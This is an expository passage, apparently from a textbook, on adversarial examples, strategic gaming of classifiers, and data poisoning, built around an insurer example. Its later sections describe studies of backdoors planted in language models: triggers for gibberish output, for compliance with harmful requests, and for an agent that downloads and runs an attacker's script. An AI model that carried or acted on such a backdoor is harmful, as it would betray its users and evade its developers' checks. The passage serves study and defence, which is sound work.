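They found that guided changes caused far more errors than random noise of the same size. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, guided changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel raised the targeted networks' error rate to 100%. Random noise of that size gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, barely above the 2% on unaltered digits. Developers who had tested these networks only with random noise would have thought them robust.

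The altered digits also fooled other networks, though less reliably. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images into two halves. Digits altered to fool one network caused an error rate of 26.2% in a network of a different design trained on the same half, and 5.9% in a network trained on the other half. When they enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel, these rates rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size still caused less than 3% errors. An attacker can therefore fool a model by using a substitute that shares none of its training data, though this takes larger changes.

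The benefit of a lower error rate depends on how the adversary searches. Halving the insurer's miss rate to 4% would roughly double the number of random tries needed for a 95% chance of at least one miss, from 36 to 74. It may make little difference against a guided search. Gilmer and colleagues cite a synthetic task on which an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model's test error was below one in 100 million. At that rate, random tries would take about 300 million attempts for the same 95% chance.

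The team disagreed about what follows. Most thought that more errors among the inputs open to an attacker can only make a classifier easier to attack, and they criticised defences that increase test error. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, replied that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security. He thought it mattered more whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against several models. The insurer's example partly supports both sides. The number of weaknesses in the model affects how long a fraudster searching without guidance takes to find one, but it no longer matters once everyone copies the same successful claim.

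### How near the errors lie

A network can be reliable under random noise and still have errors close to almost every image. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors might lie in tiny pockets scattered everywhere, as rational numbers lie among the real numbers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler cause, that networks behave much like linear functions. A linear function of many inputs can change a lot when every input changes slightly in the right direction, because the small effects add up.

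In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used this geometry to predict how near the errors should be. Adding Gaussian noise to a correctly classified image with n pixel values means adding to each value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The squared length of the noise is the sum of n squares that average s², so the length is close to s√n. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the length is about 388s.

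Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance D from the clean image. The noise produces an error only if it carries the image more than D in the direction perpendicular to the boundary. In that one direction, the noise is a single normal random number with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. If the error rate under noise is μ, then

D = −s Φ⁻¹(μ)

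where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, D is 2.33s. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Random noise spreads its length over 150,528 directions, nearly all of them useless for causing an error, whereas a guided search can put the whole change into the one that matters. With s = 0.1, the distance to the boundary is 0.23, an average change of about 0.0006 per pixel value.

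Cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 noisy copies to 1 in a million only about doubles the distance to a flat boundary, to 4.75s. Such low error rates are also hard to reach. Ford and colleagues trained a network on small photographs with noise of s = 0.15, and it still misclassified 22.5% of new photographs with the same noise.

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error, then used a guided search to find the nearest error. Most images came close to the formula's prediction. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The noisy copies were a distance of about 31 from the original photograph. The formula predicted that the nearest "poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246,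 and the search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape, but it bounds the distance to an error from the noisy copies, not from the clean image. If a noisy copy is an error with probability μ, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −s Φ⁻¹(μ). A flat boundary gives exactly this distance, so no other shape with the same error rate can give a larger one. With 1% error, at least half of the noisy copies are within 2.33s of an error, so their robust error against changes of that size is at least 50%.

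The clean image can be much further from an error than its noisy copies are. A model could be right about everything within 389.6s of the clean image and wrong about everything beyond. The length of the noise varies so little that only about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside this sphere, and a typical copy would be just 1.6s from an error, as the theorem requires. So for clean images, the figure of 2.33s depends on the flat-boundary model and on measurements showing that real networks roughly fit it. Ford and colleagues found an exception in a digit-reading network trained to withstand small changes. It resisted such changes better than an ordinary network but was less accurate under noise with s = 0.3 (78.2% against 96.9%).

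### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The geometry links errors under noise to errors under guided search, but it doesn't explain why networks err under noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks rely on patterns that do predict the right answer but that an adversary can change without a person noticing.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of y · f(x) under P is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive even after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to each input:

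average of [ smallest value of y · f(x + δ) over allowed changes δ ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature is predictive under P, but an adversary can remove or reverse its connection with the label. Ordinary training encourages a model to use any useful feature, robust or not, and using these features also improves its score on a held-out test from P.

To find out whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every image looked mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They chose the new labels at random, so the visible content of the images was almost no help in predicting them. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it scored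 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. On a version of the larger ImageNet collection with nine groups of animals, it scored 87.9%, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the originals.

The second network could hardly have learned to recognise real cats from the alterations if they had been meaningless quirks of the first. In a harder version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave every altered image from one class the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers. The new networks still classified 43.7% and 64.4% of ordinary images correctly.

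The theory could also explain why substitutes work. Two networks trained on separate samples from P will tend to learn the same predictive patterns, so a change that manipulates those patterns can fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the images that looked mislabelled. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

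Ilyas and colleagues' account is compatible with the geometry of Ford and colleagues, since noise should disrupt delicate patterns more than obvious ones, but it doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that neither fool other networks nor teach a new network anything useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether a pattern is useful if it helps only under one method of training, and proposes measuring its usefulness across several methods. Neither objection disproves the result that ordinary training can pick up predictive patterns that an adversary can reverse.

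Some non-robust features are easy to see. In Biggio and colleagues' experiment, the keyword "/Linearized" was good evidence that a PDF file was legitimate, and anyone could add it to a malicious one.

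## How people change their data to suit a known rule

Someone who knows how a rule works can exploit it without searching for its errors, as long as they know which inputs it accepts and how much money or effort it would take to produce one. Ordinary applicants can work this out as well as criminals can. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of school admissions. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child will do at school, so a model trained on past pupils would use it. But books are cheap, and parents who knew the rule could fill an attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, meaning tactics that give an unintended advantage without breaking any rules. The same analysis covers forgery if it counts the risk of being caught along with the money and effort.

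### Strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game with two players. The first, say a lender, publishes a rule h. The second, an applicant with true features x, sees the rule and may present different features x′. If acceptance is worth b to the applicant and changing x into x′ costs c(x, x′), the applicant presents

r(x) = the x′ that maximises b · h(x′) − c(x, x′)

where h(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. An applicant whom the rule already accepts changes nothing. Anyone else finds the cheapest x′ that the rule accepts and switches to it if it costs less than b. The lender sees only r(x) but wants to be right about the original applicant, so it looks for the rule that makes h(r(x)) match the truth y as often as possible. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player commits to a move and the other responds.

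Suppose the lender's pass mark is 50, a loan is worth £200 to an applicant, and each extra point costs £20. Applicants will buy up to 10 points to reach the pass mark, assuming that those who only break even also buy, so everyone with a true score of 40 or more passes. Suppose there are 100 applicants at every whole-number score, and that those with true scores of 50 or more would repay while the rest would default. Before applicants knew the rule, the lender made no mistakes. Now it accepts 1,000 people with true scores from 40 to 49, all of whom will default.

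If the lender raises the mark to 60, only people with true scores of 50 or more can afford to reach it. The lender again makes no mistakes, but only if every good applicant with a score from 50 to 59 games the rule, at an average cost of £110, because it refuses anyone in that range who reports their score honestly. If only a share g of applicants are willing to game, a mark of 50 wrongly accepts 1,000g people and a mark of 60 wrongly refuses 1,000(1 − g). The higher mark makes fewer mistakes only if more than half of applicants game. A lender that loses ten times as much on a default as on turning away a good customer would prefer the higher mark once more than 1 in 11 gamed, even though the good applicants it refused would be honest.

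Real applicants have many features, and finding the best rule can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for "separable" costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max{0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)}

The cost of buying books fits this form because it is the price of the new collection minus the value of the old one. Let m be the smallest value of c₂ among the inputs that a rule accepts. Anyone who games the rule will choose an input with that value, so applicants pass if c₁(x) is greater than m − b. Any rule, however complicated, therefore divides applicants at one value of c₁, and the lender only has to learn the best value. This method beat a standard classifier on data about spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were only roughly right.

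Hardt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for general cost functions, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that no efficient algorithm can find even a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve, unless the problem classes P and PLS are the same.

### Gaming and real improvement

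Gaming changes how likely people with a given score are to repay, as well as how many people have that score. Before the lender's applicants knew the rule, everyone who presented a score of 50 would have repaid. Afterwards, 1,100 people present a 50, with true scores from 40 to 50, and only 100 of them (9%) will repay. The ratio bound that limited the damage after the hailstorm is useless here because a score of 50 followed by a default never occurred under P, so no finite L covers it.

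Some ways of raising a score also make the applicant more likely to repay, so a higher score is not always misleading. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, distinguish causal features, which affect the outcome, from spurious ones, which are correlated with it only through a common cause. In their example, income affects whether a borrower repays, while education may predict repayment only because both reflect social background. Applicants who change a spurious feature are gaming the rule, but those who change a causal one may become better borrowers.

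Góis and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors once people have responded to it. For example, suppose that borrowers repay if their income in thousands of pounds, plus a hidden amount u, is at least 30, and that u is either −5 or 5. Everyone who earns 35 or more will repay, and nobody who earns less than 25 will. Between those figures, the lender can't tell who will repay. If it demands 35, and applicants are willing and able to raise their incomes by up to 10, everyone in the uncertain range will reach 35 and repay. The lender correctly refuses those who stay below 25. If applicants raise their incomes by more than expected, more of them will reach 35, but they will all repay too.

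The proof requires that everyone in the uncertain range can make the improvement. A good borrower who earns 28 and can't earn more gets no loan. The proof also assumes that applicants actually change their features. A forged payslip raises the income on the form but doesn't change the applicant's ability to repay, so forgers can fake causal features as easily as spurious ones unless the lender checks them.

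Using only causal features also discards information. Góis and colleagues show that when the conditions for a perfect rule don't hold, the error after people respond has two parts, one from the change in the distribution and one from ignoring features that would have helped. A causal rule has lower error only when it reduces the first part by more than it adds to the second. Applicants may also benefit from such a rule, because someone who manipulates their data to get a loan they can't repay suffers the consequences of defaulting.

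### When retraining settles

Many companies respond to gaming by retraining their models on recent data. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for any setting where a model changes the data that it goes on to meet, of which strategic classification is one case. Write Q(h) for the distribution that results from using rule h. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible err(h, Q(h)), the error on the data that it brings about itself. It is performatively stable if no other rule would do better on those same data:

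err(h, Q(h)) ≤ err(h′, Q(h)) for every rule h′

Retraining stops at a stable rule, because the new data give no reason to change it. Whether it ever reaches one depends mainly on how strongly people respond. Suppose an insurer finds that claims exceed true losses by £100 on average, and deducts £100 from every payment. Claimants then add a further a pounds for each pound deducted, so the next deduction is

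d(next) = 100 + a · d

If a is 0.5, the deductions are £100, £150, £175 and so on, approaching £200. If a is 1 or more, they grow without limit. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if a small change in the rule causes a small enough change in the data, provided that the measure of error is smooth and curved enough that a slight shift in the data changes the best rule only slightly.

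A pass mark doesn't meet these conditions, because a one-point change in the mark changes the scores many applicants present. If all the lender's applicants are willing to game and the mark is 50, nearly everyone who presents a 50 defaults. Suppose the lender later learns which applicants would have repaid, including those it refused. It raises the mark to 51, but applicants raise their scores to match, so it raises the mark again. When the mark reaches 55, the applicants who present a 55 have true scores from 45 to 55. Refusing them would turn away 600 good borrowers to avoid 500 defaulters, so the lender stays at 55. This rule is stable but not optimal, since the lender would make no mistakes with a mark of 60.

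Retraining never settles on one mark if half the applicants at each score don't game the rule. The table shows how many mistakes the lender would expect, using the data collected under each mark, if it raised the mark by a point or went back to 50.

| Current mark | Mistakes if raised by one point | Mistakes at a mark of 50 | Lender's next mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 500 | 51 |
| 51 | 200 | 450 | 52 |
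| 52 | 300 | 400 | 53 |
| 53 | 400 | 350 | 50 |

As the mark rises, the lender refuses more honest applicants who score 50 or just above and would repay. When the mark reaches 53, there are enough of these applicants to make 50 look like the best mark, and the cycle starts again, so no mark is stable. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves more generally that stable rules cease to exist in the standard model if any fraction of people, chosen at random, do not act strategically.

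A retrained model can fit its training data well and still make large errors in use. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a policymaker who predicts an outcome from three behaviours, the most informative of which is also the easiest to change. An ordinary linear regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. After retraining, the error was 1.9 on the training data and 1,491 in use. The next model relied on the most informative behaviour again, and its error in use returned to about 4,200. The models were still alternating in this way after 1,000 rounds. A rule that allowed for people's responses from the start had a higher training error than the others, at 7.3, but its error in use was only 6.9.

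Retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest round, can dampen such swings. In a similar simulation in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), this reduced the rule's error once in use from about 4,000 to 8.4 after two rounds of retraining and 2.1 after a hundred. The rule designed in advance to account for manipulation had an error of 1.9. The policymaker still had to make very bad decisions in the first rounds to learn. Retraining also lets fabricated examples into the training data, which an adversary can exploit in other ways.

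### People who do not respond perfectly

These examples assume that people know the rule exactly and respond in their own best interest. If this were true, applicants would either raise their scores exactly to the pass mark or leave them unchanged, so a graph of the scores would show a gap below the mark and a spike at it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that real data often lack this pattern. American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for loans at the best rates, but scores in a 2003 dataset showed no jump there. Yelp rounds restaurant ratings to the nearest half star, which gives restaurants a reason to post fake reviews that would push them over a rounding point, but the ratings showed no significant jump at those points either.

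The number of scores on New York's high-school exit exams jumped at the pass marks because the teachers marking the papers raised some scores just enough to pass. The jumps disappeared after the state reformed grading in 2012. The teachers knew the rule and controlled the score completely, whereas students could influence it only by studying harder. The sharp response in the standard model therefore seems to suit people who can write whatever number they like, such as forgers, better than people who have to change their behaviour.

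Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a "noisy response" model, in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule, with errors that vary randomly between people. In the lender's case, some applicants would aim for 48 and others for 53. Because their targets are spread out, a small change in the pass mark causes only a small change in the data, and stable rules exist again. The best pass mark is also lower than in the standard model. A lender that expects perfect gaming sets a high mark, like the 60 in the example, and forces good applicants to pay to reach it. Jagadeesan and colleagues call this expense the social burden, and they prove that the standard model leads to the rule with the highest burden among a broad class of assumptions about how people behave.

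### The Kenyan field experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested strategic classification on people in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya offer "digital credit", small loans that an app approves after analysing how the applicant uses their phone. About 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan at the time. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and built a similar app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of texts they sent in the evening. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to the app's predictions about them. The average weekly payment was about the size of a typical digital loan ($4.80).

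They first had to find out how hard each behaviour was to change. In some weeks participants received a fixed payment and used their phones as usual. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, for instance 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour by z units costs a person ½Cz², so each further unit costs more than the last. Someone who earns β per unit will then stop at

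z = β / C

Since the researchers chose β and observed z, they could estimate C. They estimated that a reward of one cent per text produced about 29 extra texts a week, while one cent per outgoing call produced only about two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to increase than outgoing ones, because someone else has to make them. The most able tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as the least able tenth.

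The loss of accuracy comes mostly from these differences between people. If everyone sent exactly 29 extra texts, the researchers could subtract 29 and lose no accuracy. When some people send 10 extra texts and others send 60, the number of texts partly measures skill at gaming. This can help if the skilled people are the ones a lender wants, but otherwise it adds noise. To find the strategy-robust rule, the researchers use the estimated costs to predict how people will respond to each possible rule, then pick the one that should be most accurate after those responses. To predict income, a standard rule used outgoing calls, outgoing texts and incoming texts. The robust rule kept nearly the same weight on calls, cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to change.

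In the last phase, the app offered participants a reward, often up to 1,000 shillings, if it classified them as a particular kind of person, such as someone with a high income. The researchers randomly assigned them a standard or a robust rule and either kept the rule secret or disclosed it. One disclosed rule, given in an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent and 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. The app also had sliders that showed what different amounts of each behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error in payments (the root mean squared error), pooled over all the characteristics the app tried to predict.

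| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23% (95% range roughly 11% to 35%). When the robust rule was disclosed, its error was 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule (roughly 1% to 18%). Both ranges are based on the standard errors that Björkegren and colleagues report. The 2020 version of the study put the 9.3% figure at about 8%. The robust rule's own error was 11% higher when disclosed than when secret. When both rules were public, the robust one was significantly more accurate across all predictions combined, though not for income alone.

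The experiment supports the general approach better than it supports the exact model. The model predicted that the standard rule's error would rise to $7.78 after disclosure, but the researchers observed only $4.64, so people gamed the rule much less than perfectly rational people would have. Phone use was also a weak predictor of income to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation. Participants had a week to respond, and they had to make real calls and send real texts to earn a few dollars. The effort required would be very different for a fraudster who could feed the app an invented call log.

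Estimating costs by experiment is expensive, but there may be cheaper ways. Björkegren and colleagues found almost the same relative costs when they used only one randomly chosen week per person, which suggests that a lender who sees each applicant once could estimate them too. They also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but in simulations, rules based on the guesses predicted income after disclosure substantially better than the standard rule did. For intelligence, they made almost no difference.

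A simpler defence is to leave out any feature that people can easily change. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats every behaviour as either impossible to fake or worthless, when most lie in between. In their simulations, dropping the most easily changed features sometimes made predictions worse, because those features still carried some information.

### Secrecy, ambiguity and explanation

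The same experiment shows that keeping the rule secret can work, at least for a while. Participants who knew only what the app was trying to predict often guessed wrong about how to influence it. Only 38.5% of the estimated effects on their behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when they could see the rule. In the income challenge, people who had not seen the rule tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

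Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a reliable defence, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a digital lender in 2015. A fraudster studied its approvals for several months using 30 SIM cards, worked out what got applications approved, then took $30,000 in one day and vanished. The lender could not adjust gradually, as it might have if many applicants had slowly learned a public rule. Secrecy also affects honest people more than persistent criminals, because someone who needs one loan applies once and learns little from a refusal, while a fraudster can keep applying under different numbers to test the rule.

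A lender can also reveal part of the rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies people who have beliefs about which of several rules is in force, and a decision-maker who announces a set of rules that includes the real one. Suppose the lender with a mark of 50 says only that the mark is 50 or 60, and applicants think the two equally likely. Reaching 50 now gives them a half chance of a £200 loan, so they will pay at most £100 to reach it, which buys five points. Only people with true scores of 45 or more will game, which cuts the number of defaulters from 1,000 to 500. But good applicants with scores from 55 to 59 will pay an average of £60 to reach 60 in case that is the mark, although they would have passed anyway. Choosing the best set to announce is NP-hard if people's beliefs can take any form.

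Ambiguity discourages gaming here because a pass mark makes the reward all or nothing. In the Kenyan experiment, payments rose steadily with each call, so uncertainty about the rate would leave the average incentive unchanged. Björkegren and colleagues note that this uncertainty would discourage gaming only among people who dislike risk. They add that a vague rule defeats the purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how a decision-maker judges them.

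The lender may not have a choice under the law. Articles 13 to 15 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation require organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them. The phrase does not specify how much detail is enough. A list of the main factors would be harder to game than the formula and sliders that the Kenyan participants received, but it would also tell applicants less about why they were refused.

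The features in a lender's rule determine how much it loses by explaining the rule. If the rule rewards paying off debts, and the lender confirms the payments with the creditor, an applicant who follows the published advice becomes a better risk. Advice to send fewer texts helps only people who want to game the rule. Checking also makes false points more expensive. If a point cost £50 instead of £20, the lender's applicants could profitably buy only four, and a public mark of 50 would admit 400 defaulters instead of 1,000.

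## How fabricated inputs corrupt training data and monitoring samples

A fabricated claim can keep causing harm after the insurer has paid it. The insurer has little reason to investigate a claim that looked honest, so its records list the claim as genuine, and its developers train the next version of the model on those records.

In the insurer's test, the model passed 40 of the 500 fabricated claims. If the next 10,000 claims are similar, 40 forgeries will enter the records as genuine, and 0.4% of the new training labels will be wrong. These errors do more damage than 40 random ones would, because they all involve the kinds of forgery that the model already misses, and retraining on them reinforces the mistake.

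Copying makes the records worse. When all 500 fabricated claims copied one successful forgery, the model passed every copy and its error rate rose to 5.6%. The insurer's records for that period would list 10,000 genuine claims, 60 of them wrongly flagged. A held-out test on those records would count each payment to a forger as a correct decision. The measured error would therefore be 0.6%, and the insurer would think its model had improved from 1%.

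### Poisoning with and without a trigger

Poisoning means placing fabricated examples in a model's training data. The forgers in this example poisoned the insurer's data by accident, since they only wanted the money. Deliberate attackers may want to raise the model's general error until it is useless, change its answer on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor. NIST, the US standards agency, calls these availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then gives the output the attacker chose.

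A fraud ring could plant a backdoor in the insurer's model using only honest claims. Suppose its members spend a year submitting small, genuine claims whose invoices all carry the same unusual reference code. The insurer pays the claims and correctly labels them genuine, and the retrained model learns to associate the code with genuine claims. The ring can then put the code on forged invoices. Checking the training labels would not expose the plan, because the labels are all correct.

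A held-out test with reliable labels will reveal poisoning that raises the overall error, but it will probably miss a backdoor, because ordinary claims almost never contain the trigger.

### The Kearns and Li limit

How much poisoning can a learning algorithm withstand? In 1985 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a worst-case model for studying this, now known as malicious noise. Each training example is an honest draw from P, correctly labelled, with probability 1 − η. With probability η, an adversary who knows everything about the algorithm chooses both the input and the label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below e on P unless

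η < e / (1 + e)

To achieve an error of 1%, the corrupted share of the training data must stay below 0.99%. This limit holds for almost any class of rules, regardless of how much data or computing power is available.

For example, suppose 1% of all claims carry invoices from a newly opened garage. These claims are either all genuine or all fabricated, and only their labels indicate which. The insurer trains on 10,000 claims, of which an adversary controls 0.99%, or 99. About 99 of the honest examples come from the garage and are labelled correctly. The adversary submits 99 examples that look like claims from the garage but have the opposite label. Whichever label is correct, the training data contains about 99 garage claims labelled genuine and 99 labelled fabricated, so the algorithm has to guess. If it guesses wrong, it misclassifies all the garage's claims, which are 1% of the total. Collecting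 more data doesn't help, because the number of examples with each label grows equally. An adversary that controls a larger share can make the surplus examples honest and keep the same balance. Kearns and Li's proof draws positive and negative examples from separate sources, but it relies on the same balance.

Random mistakes are much less harmful, because an adversary can concentrate its errors on one kind of claim. If clerks mislabelled 10% of claims regardless of content, about 90 of every 100 labels for the garage would still be right, and the algorithm could follow the majority. Kearns and Li contrast their limit with a result by Angluin and Laird, who showed that for some classes of rules, algorithms can learn despite any rate of random mislabelling below 50%.

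Rearranging the formula shows that when a share η of the training data is corrupted, no algorithm can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). If the 500 copied forgeries enter the training data as genuine, η is 5% and the insurer cannot guarantee an error below 5.3%. The forgeries may do less harm in practice, since the limit assumes the least favourable distribution and a perfectly informed adversary.

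Some fraud detectors learn only from genuine claims and flag anything that looks different. Kearns and Li found that an algorithm that learns from only one kind of example may tolerate far less corrupted data than one that learns from both. They studied rules that accept an input only if it meets every condition on a list. If the inputs have n yes-or-no features, an algorithm that learns such rules from positive examples alone can tolerate a corrupted share of less than e/(n − 1), where e is the target error. With 21 features and a target error of 1%, that is 0.05%, or one example in 2,000.

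The 0.99% figure applies to models that always give the same answer to the same input. A model that flipped a coin for each of the garage's claims would get half of them wrong whatever the truth was, for an error of 0.5% instead of a possible 1%. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) settled a question open since 1999 by proving that randomisation can halve the guaranteed error in general, using an amount of data proportional to the VC dimension. With a randomised model, a guaranteed error of 1% is possible for a corrupted share of up to about 1.96%. But the insurer would gain little from flipping coins if forgers could resubmit, because a claim that passes half the time needs only two attempts on average.

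### Why 250 documents can be enough

The Kearns and Li limit applies to average error on P. A backdoor barely affects that average because its trigger almost never occurs in ordinary inputs. An attacker may therefore be able to plant a backdoor with a much smaller share of the data.

Large language models are an obvious target because their developers train them on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and their training data ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces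 of words). Larger models got more data, as is standard practice, but the researchers also varied the amount of data for the two smallest sizes.

The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from a real text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers measured the perplexity of the model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text was, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

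The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The number of documents needed therefore stayed about the same as models grew, while their share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20.

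If 250 documents are enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model, adding clean data offers no protection. It may even help the attacker, because a developer who collects more text has more places where poison can get in. A defender who assumes that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the data would wrongly conclude from these figures that larger datasets are safer. At 0.1%, the attacker would need about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest. A likely reason dilution fails is that the clean documents don't contain the trigger, so no number of them provides evidence against what the model learns about it from the poisoned ones.

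Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. In the first, they continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model with poison that made it switch from English to German, at rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers use a smaller dataset to turn a model into an assistant, with a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

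The number 250 applies to a simple backdoor, though, which makes a model produce gibberish. That behavior is easy to teach and of limited use to a criminal. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether backdoors planted this way survive the further training that developers do before releasing a model. When they continued training the models with a backdoor for switching to German on clean data, the backdoor gradually weakened.

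### Later experiments on counts and shares

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The poison was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script whenever a file path contained a certain company's name. On test prompts containing such a path, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal capability test would not have revealed the backdoor.

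Most of this success came from changing how the researchers wrote the poison. Sample conversations that demonstrated the malicious behaviour succeeded only 3.2% of the time in the largest model. The 92.7% came from ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that stated the rule as a fact. Such prose is also harder to filter out because it looks like other documentation.

However, a strong backdoor of this kind took far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% share amounted to about 500,000. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, cutting the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. The success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, with a single training run at each level. Every model in the study trained on the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their share changed together, and the experiment cannot show which mattered.

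*SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples independently in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even where poison made up almost half of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. These results support measuring poison by count instead of percentage, although the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. They also show that the number needed depends on the task. The attacker also faced an upper limit, because the backdoor tended to stay hidden only when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones.

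In models trained on DNA sequences, the share of poisoned data seems to matter, not just the number of poisoned examples. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) reports that no backdoor worked until poison reached about 0.35% of the training data, and that those that could be planted were fully effective by 1%. These thresholds were similar for two models trained on datasets of different sizes, which is hard to explain if only the number matters. But the comparison covers only two models, and the poison increased gradually within each run, so the number and share of poisoned examples grew together.

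None of these experiments establishes a safe level of poisoned data. A developer who knows only that less than 0.1% of the data is poisoned has little reason for confidence, because 0.1% of a large dataset can be hundreds of thousands of examples.

### Voting among models trained on separate slices

A defence can avoid the question of shares if it guarantees that a certain number of poisoned examples will not matter. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by having many models vote.

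The developer divides the training data into k slices and trains a separate model on each. All k models vote on every new input, and the most common answer becomes the output. The developer assigns each example to a slice using a hash function, which turns the example's content into a number. Because the assignment depends only on that content, adding or removing one example changes only one slice. One poisoned example can therefore corrupt at most one model and change at most one vote.

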